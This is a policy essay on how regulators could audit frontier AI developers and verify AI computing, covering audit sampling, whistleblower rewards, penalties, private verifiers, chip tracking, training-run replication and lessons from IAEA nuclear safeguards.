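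A small number of audits can expose a widespread problem. If staff don't understand a quarter of a company's research projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project. If the share is only 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that yet requires such tests. They found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, which supports their worry but doesn't show that the audits would work. An oral exam is harder to fake than a signature, but it tests knowledge rather than honesty. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the aviation regulator could probably have passed one, since they understood the danger of the 737 MAX's software.

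### Rewards for whistleblowers

Employees often know about breaches that inspectors would struggle to find. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of the cases and auditors about 10%.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where many frauds are committed against government programmes, a whistleblower can usually claim 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Among whistleblowing employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given significantly different duties.

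Rewards may also prevent fraud. Since 2010, a US law has promised whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty in securities cases that bring in more than $1 million. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared firms where such rewards were new with firms where state laws had probably already offered similar ones. Accounting fraud became 12% to 22% less likely at the firms where the rewards were new.

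California's AI law protects employees who report dangers but doesn't pay them. A 10% to 30% share of the $1 million maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is a weak incentive when some AI researchers earn millions a year. A fund that paid fixed rewards based on the danger exposed would work better. Officials would need time to filter out mistaken or malicious tips, but a small inspectorate could use even a few good ones to decide where to look.

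### Getting findings on the record

At the fourth stage, an auditor may weaken or drop a finding to please the company. The remedy with the best evidence is back-checks, which were tested in Gujarat, though as part of a larger package of reforms. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, and the government would approve its standards.

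Publishing findings can influence companies that inspectors never visit. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about large fines. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared the effects of fines just above and just below the cutoff for a press release. After a press release, other workplaces broke fewer safety rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

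However, simply counting findings can discourage openness. In Chile, auditors ran more than twice as many checks on public contracts awarded by auction as on comparable direct awards, and found twice as many infractions. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) show in *Distortion by Audit* that audits led officials to use auctions less, even though auctions are more transparent. Similarly, an AI developer that keeps detailed records gives a checklist auditor more to criticise. Auditors could reduce this problem by ranking findings by severity and treating a missing record as a serious fault.

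### Penalties that rise, and repairs that someone tests

At the fifth stage, a penalty or order has to follow. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives repeat and serious air polluters a special status that brings closer scrutiny and higher fines, much as in Harrington's scheme of lightly and strictly watched firms. In *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer used data on American plants to model what would happen without this escalation. If the agency collected the same total in fines but stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly, pollution damage would be 164% higher. This estimate comes from a model, not an experiment, but it suggests that how an agency distributes its fines greatly affects pollution damage.

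A fine can also change the behaviour of companies that weren't fined. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, 2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds the following year, mostly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

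A regulator needs few resources to escalate penalties, but the penalties have to start higher for frontier AI, where a first breach can do permanent damage. The regulator should therefore be able to stop a release or a test after one serious breach, and use rising fines for late reports and incomplete records.

The sixth stage, correcting the fault, has the least research behind it. The obvious safeguard is to set a deadline for each repair and then have someone outside the company repeat the failed test. Repeating one test costs much less than a new audit. OpenAI repaired its production safeguards in the summer, but its outside evaluators hadn't verified the repairs. Under a rule like the one in comprehension audits, OpenAI couldn't have released anything that depended on those safeguards until the evaluators had verified the repairs.

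### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that private firms do much of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who also worked on the comprehension audit proposal, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such firms would regulate. The government would set the required outcome, such as high confidence that a model can't help terrorists make biological weapons. Developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed firm, which would design the tests and could impose requirements or fines. The firms would compete for clients on cost and efficiency. For biological weapons, a panel of experts would license the firms and keep evaluating their methods, and those that fell short could lose their licences.

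Weil (2026) reports in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that Connecticut has created a pilot programme in which the state may approve up to five private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed verifiers. A Californian bill that would have given certified developers protection from lawsuits failed.

Weil objects that developers would choose lenient verifiers, just as issuers of securities shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark discuss the same example and rely on the government to punish lax verifiers. Weil replies that a government with enough expertise to do this would have little need for private verifiers. I think this is overstated, because repeating a sample of tests takes far fewer experts than doing all of them. But the government would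 still need a measure of verifiers' performance, and it can't use the number of catastrophes prevented because nobody can count them.

Another problem is that there are only a handful of frontier developers. Hadfield and Clark hope a government could oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. This arrangement would save no effort with so few developers, and they concede that two or three companies couldn't sustain a competitive market of regulators. Their plan seems better suited to the many businesses that build products on AI models. For frontier developers, a regulator could assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

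Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully and insist on fixes. Weil admits that this incentive fails for the worst catastrophes. The losses would exceed anything the insurer could pay, so it would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. Frontier AI laws are mainly meant to prevent these catastrophes, so insurance could add to public inspection but not replace it.

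Licensing may also protect established companies. A $1 million audit is a minor expense for OpenAI but a serious one for a start-up, and demanding licence conditions could keep new auditors out. Revenue thresholds like California's spare small developers the heaviest duties. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting the private regulators' market share and making it easy for developers to switch between them, though this would also make it easier for a developer to leave a strict regulator.

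Secrecy also limits what auditors can publish. Brundage and colleagues propose a redacted report for the public and a full one for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. The public version could still state the level of assurance, what the auditors weren't allowed to see and how many repairs are overdue. Readers would have to trust the people who saw the full report, so at least one of them should be someone the company didn't choose.

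Finally, there may not be enough experts to do the audits. Audit requirements attract new auditors. ProMarket reports that in the European Union, when the share of companies that need a financial audit rises by ten percentage points, the average audit firm's staff grows by 3%. But Breuer, Le and Vetter (2023) found in *Audit Mandates, Audit Firms, and Auditors* that smaller firms and less experienced auditors do much of this extra work, and warn that poor audits may limit the value of the requirement. A law that suddenly required level 2 audits of every AI company could have the same result.

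One arrangement is to use scarce experts where mistakes would be most dangerous. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared auditing in nine industries and found that public bodies did more of the work where potential harm, uncertainty, secrecy and the cost of checking were high, as in aviation. The paper recommends that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests and leave most security and management audits to supervised private firms. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for the government's share, many more than the roughly 40 in the EU AI Office's safety unit. The comparison does not show which division of work between public and private auditors is most effective.

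### Cheap checking and cheap paperwork

AI could do some of the work that experts now do. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, such as running safety tests, watching for incidents and filing reports. Some expense and delay would remain, for example where a rule requires human testers or a waiting period before release.

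O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that some laws should take effect only once a tool can do most of the compliance work cheaply. In their example, the tool would determine whether a model is dangerous enough for the law to cover. It could wrongly include or miss no more than 1% of models, and could cost no more than $10,000 per model. This would help small companies, but O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the danger might arrive before the tool is ready.

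They also suggest that regulators could inspect companies less often if they use an approved tool properly. In the earlier inspection game, visiting half the time and finding half of the breaches on each visit was just enough to deter a company. If using the tool halved the number of visits, each visit would have to find every breach to deter the company equally well. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny the benefit to companies that mislead the tool, but an inspector may have to visit to discover that a company has misled it.

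AI also makes convincing paperwork cheap. In the same example, a company that spent 30 on the required documents but ignored safety made a profit of 270. If AI cut the cost of writing to 3, the profit would rise to 297. More importantly, inspectors can learn less from the documents. A detailed, consistent safety document used to be some evidence that people had spent time thinking about the risks, but AI can now write one for a company where nobody has.

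Inspectors gain most from AI when it compares a company's documents with records that the company didn't write. Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform where AI would review export licences, invoices and shipping records, and BIS or an auditor could match them with tracking data from the carrier. This could spare BIS specialists much of their manual searching. But they also warn that AI can produce fake video, which makes remote inspections of data centres less reliable. So some inspectors will still have to go in person.

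### How to divide 40 inspectors

Suppose an inspectorate has 40 inspectors, who each work 200 days a year, and oversees 200 sites. As before, a site complies if its chance of getting caught is at least 25%. If all 40 inspectors only review documents, they can read everything, but suppose that this reveals just 10% of breaches, however carefully they read. The sites then have no reason to comply. The inspectorate could divide the work like this instead:

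| Task | Inspectors | Work in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Routine review | 8 | Documents from all 200 sites, at 8 working days each |
| Deep visits | 24 | 100 unannounced visits, at 48 working days each |
| Back-checks | 8 | 40 repeat inspections, at 40 working days each |

If a deep visit finds half of the breaches at a site and every site is equally likely to be visited, the visits alone have a 25% chance of catching a breach. Adding the routine review raises the chance to about 33%.

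The eight back-checkers could instead make about 33 more deep visits, which would raise the chance to 40%. But that assumes deep visits find half of all breaches. If they became a formality and found only a fifth, the chance would fall below 25% under either plan, and without back-checks nobody would notice the decline. Suppose 20 of the back-checks go to sites that passed a deep visit, and a fifth of those sites are breaking the rules. Even if a back-check finds only half of all breaches, the 20 back-checks would have an 88% chance of catching at least one site. The other 20 could test sites that had only a document review.

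The inspectorate also has to choose where to make its deep visits. *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an essay on export compliance, argues that identical scripted audits of every distributor will have little effect if a few bad actors do most of the diverting. But even a site that knows it looks safe must face some chance of a visit. In this example, every site needs at least a one in three chance of a deep visit to stay above the 25% threshold. That uses about 67 of the 100 visits and leaves about 33 for the sites that look riskiest or that a whistleblower has reported.

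## Can technical verification of computing make up for scarce inspectors?

Supporters of technical checks on AI chips often point to nuclear inspection, where a few hundred people keep track of material at more than a thousand sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, a system called safeguards. The IAEA's *Safeguards* (2022) puts the number of inspectors who regularly travel to sites at about 275, while heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts it at 350. In 2023 the IAEA had 848 safeguards staff and covered 1,367 facilities and other locations on a budget of about €190 million. That is roughly €139,000 per site and, on the lower count, one travelling inspector for every five sites.

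Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent an average of only 52 days each in the field in 2021, and equipment covers much of the time between visits. In 2025 the agency had nearly 1,400 cameras in place and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). A seal is a coin-sized device with a unique pattern. An inspector closes a container of nuclear material with the seal, photographs the seal, and can return years later to check whether anyone has opened the container. If no one has, the inspector doesn't have to measure the contents again.

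### Correct and complete declarations

All this equipment monitors material that inspectors already know about. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq checked the nuclear material and sites that the government had declared. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had also been running secret facilities to make weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors had tested whether Iraq's declaration was correct, meaning that everything in it was true, but it was incomplete because it left out the secret facilities.

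The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. It lets them enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes with two hours' notice. They made 183 such visits in 2018, about 6% of their field checks that year, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cotton cloth and send the dust to a laboratory that can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material. After short-notice visits in 2019 and 2020, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three places that Iran had not declared.

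The IAEA reports separately on whether countries' declarations are correct and whether they are complete. For 2023 it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 74 countries, but for another 107 it could say this only of declared material. Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* explains that even the stronger conclusion means only that inspectors found no indication of anything undeclared, which is not proof that everything was declared. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 47 of the 191 countries with safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force. The agency no longer draws any conclusion for 13 countries whose old agreements suspend its right to inspect, though it could have kept passing them if it required only complete paperwork.

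Equipment doesn't help much if a government keeps inspectors out or a war makes visits impossible. The IAEA stopped all field checks in Iran in February because of the military conflict, and by June it had managed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026).

### What inspectors could check about AI computing

Many proposals for AI build on Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory, and that developers keep enough records to show inspectors which training run produced those weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could stockpile them secretly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a related check and credits it to Shavit. An auditor sends cryptographic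 challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into three tasks, much as the IAEA does. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared uses of computing were as described, that known data centres had no undeclared uses, and that no data centres were hidden. Five methods could help with these checks.

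The simplest check is to count the chips. An inspector compares serial numbers with a register, which shows that the listed chips were on site that day. US officers already do this in end-use checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using the count to exempt data centres with too few chips, or the wrong kind, for a large training run. Seals could avoid some recounting, though technicians probably open servers for repairs far more often than nuclear plant staff open storage casks.

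A trusted server can also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Hong Kong, some 2,600 kilometres away. The test doesn't identify the building, and a slow reply proves little, because a congested network also causes delay. Someone still has to confirm that the chip answering is the one in the register.

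A developer's records of a training run show how many chips it used, for how long and on what data, but on their own they are just another declaration by the developer. They would be stronger evidence if the chips kept logs that the developer couldn't alter. Modern chips have some of the necessary features, such as secure boot, which makes a chip run only approved software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says only that such features "may" enable verification.

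An inspector can test a training record by repeating part of the run. Developers regularly save a model's weights during training. The inspector picks a stretch between two saved versions at random, starts from the earlier one, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the later one. The two won't match exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so both sides have to agree on a tolerance beforehand. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the inspector repeats 30 of them, using 3% of the original computation. If a tenth of the stretches were falsely described, the inspector has a 96% chance of picking at least one. If only 1% were false, the chance is 26%. Researchers have tried such methods on small models, but frontier runs are much larger.

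A successful repeat shows that the declared run took place, but not that the developer did nothing else. Sensors outside the chips could help detect undeclared work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes measuring a data centre's power, heat and network traffic. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, whereas answering users' questions usually requires less traffic between chips. The draft also suggests limiting the speed of connections between chips, so that a site could run existing models but not train a large new one.

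Inspectors can also use power readings to test whether a developer's declaration is complete. As calculated earlier, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. If inspectors estimate that much work from the power readings and the developer's declared runs add up to only 2 × 10^25, the developer has to explain the missing third. This test works only for buildings that inspectors know about.

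| Method | What it can prove | Does it exist today? | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | The listed chips were on site that day | Yes | Visit, read serial numbers and make sure the machines work |
| Location signal | A chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | Yes, for some chips | Match chips to the register and look for tampering |
| Training records | What the developer says it did, and more if chips keep their own logs | Records do; a verification system based on chip logs doesn't | Compare them with other evidence and question staff |
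| Repeating part of a run | The sampled parts happened as declared | On small models | Choose the sample and protect the equipment |
| Power and network monitoring | Roughly how much work a site does, and perhaps what kind | Meters do; dependable ways to tell training from other work are still in development | Install and seal sensors, and investigate odd readings |

Some of these plans could need more inspectors than today's regimes have. The draft treaty calls for continuous on-site verification and cites American slaughterhouses, which can't operate without federal inspectors present. Keeping one inspector at a data centre for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time staff. A hundred data centres would therefore need over 400 inspectors, more than the IAEA deploys worldwide. For the plan to be affordable, sensors would have to do most of the continuous monitoring.

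### Location checks in US law

The United States may soon require some form of location check on exported chips. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one. A companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips in other countries.

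The Chip Security Act may require less tracking than its supporters suggest. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 0 in March did not force companies to install location tracking and let existing business practices count as a security mechanism, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply: facility inspections, company attestations, and location signals. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year to impose the requirement. Eastland reports that negotiators changed the bill very little, so the final text probably keeps this flexibility.

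The law will therefore produce paper compliance if the department accepts a company's signed statement and never tests it. The inspection option also has a weakness, which Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*: the March text asks for "periodic" audits, not random ones. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the history of Lancashire's mills supports the objection. The department could fix this itself by choosing the dates at random, which "periodic" allows.

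### Nvidia's tracking software

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for Nvidia's recent chips.

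Nvidia's monitoring software began as a voluntary tool for managing data centres. Jacobs observed at the time, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, that it was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Nvidia later required Southeast Asian cloud providers to use the software if they wanted to become official partners, and that the company had developed a way to estimate a chip's location partly from network delays.

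TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's servers collects data and sends it to a service run by Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, cryptographic attestation also confirms that the hardware is genuine. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, lacks this feature. Customers can use the results to show BIS, the US export control agency, where their chips are.

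More than 100,000 chips are enrolled, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold, and the customers most likely to divert chips had the least reason to sign up early. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but it has not disclosed a timetable for the new requirement or a penalty for ignoring it.

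Nvidia also profits from the customers it is checking, as the auditors in Gujarat did. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, the Singapore firm under investigation for suspected diversion. He may be right, but a count by the seller isn't enough to establish whether chips were diverted. BIS could test the software by visiting a random sample of the sites that the software reports as clean.

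### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If a share f of the chips on a register is out of place, and an inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 1%, 300 checks give a chance of about 95%. The number of checks rises quickly as the missing share gets smaller:

| Share of chips out of place | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
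|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed to detect a given share of missing chips hardly depends on the size of the register, as long as the sample is a small part of it. A large country or company therefore needs few more checks than a small one, but 1% of a large register can be a dangerous number of chips. On a register of a million, 1% is 10,000 chips. If these were H100s running at 40% of peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in under ten months. The November export rule on remote access applies at 750 chips, and inspectors would need about 4,000 checks to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of that many from the same register.

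The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognise a missing chip. If they are fooled half the time, for example by replica servers like those alleged in the Super Micro case, 300 checks give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%.

The sample also has to be spread across sites. Suppose 100 data centres hold 10,000 chips each, and one of them has sold all of its chips. Inspectors who draw 300 chips at random from the whole register have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If they save on travel by picking three sites and checking 100 chips at each, the chance is only 3%. Location signals are most useful here, because an official can check the locations of 300 chips across dozens of sites in a day and send inspectors only where something looks wrong.

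Officials can combine random checks with targeting, as the IAEA now does. For each country, the agency estimates how long every possible route to weapons material would take, and checks the shortest routes most. When it applied the revised method to 45 countries, almost all needed the same number of field visits as before or fewer. An AI inspectorate could rank data centres by how quickly each could complete a large training run.

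### Chips that are on no list

Sampling can't detect chips that aren't on the register. Suppose a company registers 100,000 chips, keeps every one in place, and has another 20,000 in a building it hasn't declared. For the registered chips, f is zero, so the formula gives a zero chance of detection whether inspectors check 300 chips or all 100,000. The company would have a perfect inspection record, much like Iraq's before 1991.

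To find missing entries, officials need a list the company didn't write, such as chip makers' sales records. If the makers sold more chips than were registered, exported or scrapped, some chips are unaccounted for. Belfield says this is easier for AI than for nuclear technology, because many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes giving each chip a unique identity number, keeping a registry and recording each change of owner. But a new registry would start with gaps, since many chips have already changed hands, and it would miss chips from any country that refused to take part.

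Utility records or satellite images may also reveal a large hidden data centre, and the people who build and run it know that it exists. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has passed a separate bill to pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines in chip-smuggling cases. On a fine as large as BIS's recent $252 million penalty, that would be at least $25 million.

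None of this evidence is as sensitive as the samples IAEA inspectors collect on cotton cloths. Enriching uranium leaves particles that can stay in a building for years, but a training run leaves no such residue. If someone moves the chips and deletes the data, an inspector who arrives later may find only an empty hall with a large power supply.

### False alarms, secrets and tampering

Automatic checks on many chips produce many false alarms. Suppose a location test covers 100,000 chips, of which 100 have gone missing, and wrongly flags 1% of the chips that are in the right place. It will raise about 999 false alarms, so even if it catches all 100 missing chips, about nine in ten alarms will be false. Retesting the flagged chips cuts the false alarms to about ten if the errors are independent. But a slow connection at one site will cause the same error every time, so an officer has to go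 and look. If there are too few officers to follow up, staff may start to dismiss alarms routinely, as DCWP did with New York's bias audits when it found almost nothing wrong in them.

Developers also have secrets to protect, because repeating part of a training run requires the model's weights and data, which a rival or foreign government would want. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using physically secured chips to analyse this material confidentially. The chips could stay in the developer's building and report only whether the results matched. This would solve much of the problem within one country. It is harder between rival countries, since each would have to trust that the other hadn't secretly altered the equipment.

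Inspected parties may tamper with any sensor in a building they control. China's automatic pollution monitors made reported readings more accurate, but they still depended on the people who operated them. Belfield therefore expects inspectors to check chips for interference and compare their findings with the usage reports. Seals and protected logs can't prevent tampering but can leave evidence of it. Regulators could also treat an unexplained loss of signal as a possible breach, so that a company gains nothing by letting its sensors fail.

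*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys verification methods but assesses only their technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes. Those disputes may matter more than feasibility, because BIS already needs other governments' cooperation to visit a buyer, and better sensors won't make a reluctant government allow the visit.

### When smaller runs become dangerous

The most serious long-term objection is that all these methods rely on dangerous models needing huge numbers of chips, and better algorithms could change that. Belfield assumes that the need will continue, but concedes that the case for such institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the same concern about the small data centres it would like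 to exempt, because several of them together might be able to train a large model.

Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take 1.25 × 10^25, so a developer could train it in the same time with 1,250 chips instead of 10,000. Inspectors would have to watch many more sites, and small errors in power readings would matter more. If meters could measure a site's total work only to within 10%, a company that declared 10^26 operations could run about 10^25 more without detection, nearly enough to train another model of the same ability.

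Governments could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but then they would need more inspectors, which would worsen the shortage the technology was supposed to relieve. A better reply is that the largest data centres benefit from the new algorithms too, so the most capable models will probably still come from them. Checks on those sites could give governments some warning of what smaller developers will be able to do a few years later, but couldn't stop those developers from doing it.

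Chip checks would also miss many failures that involve no extra computing, such as Anthropic's contractor lapse. But location signals and meters could spare inspectors much of the counting, leaving them more time to test whether safeguards work.
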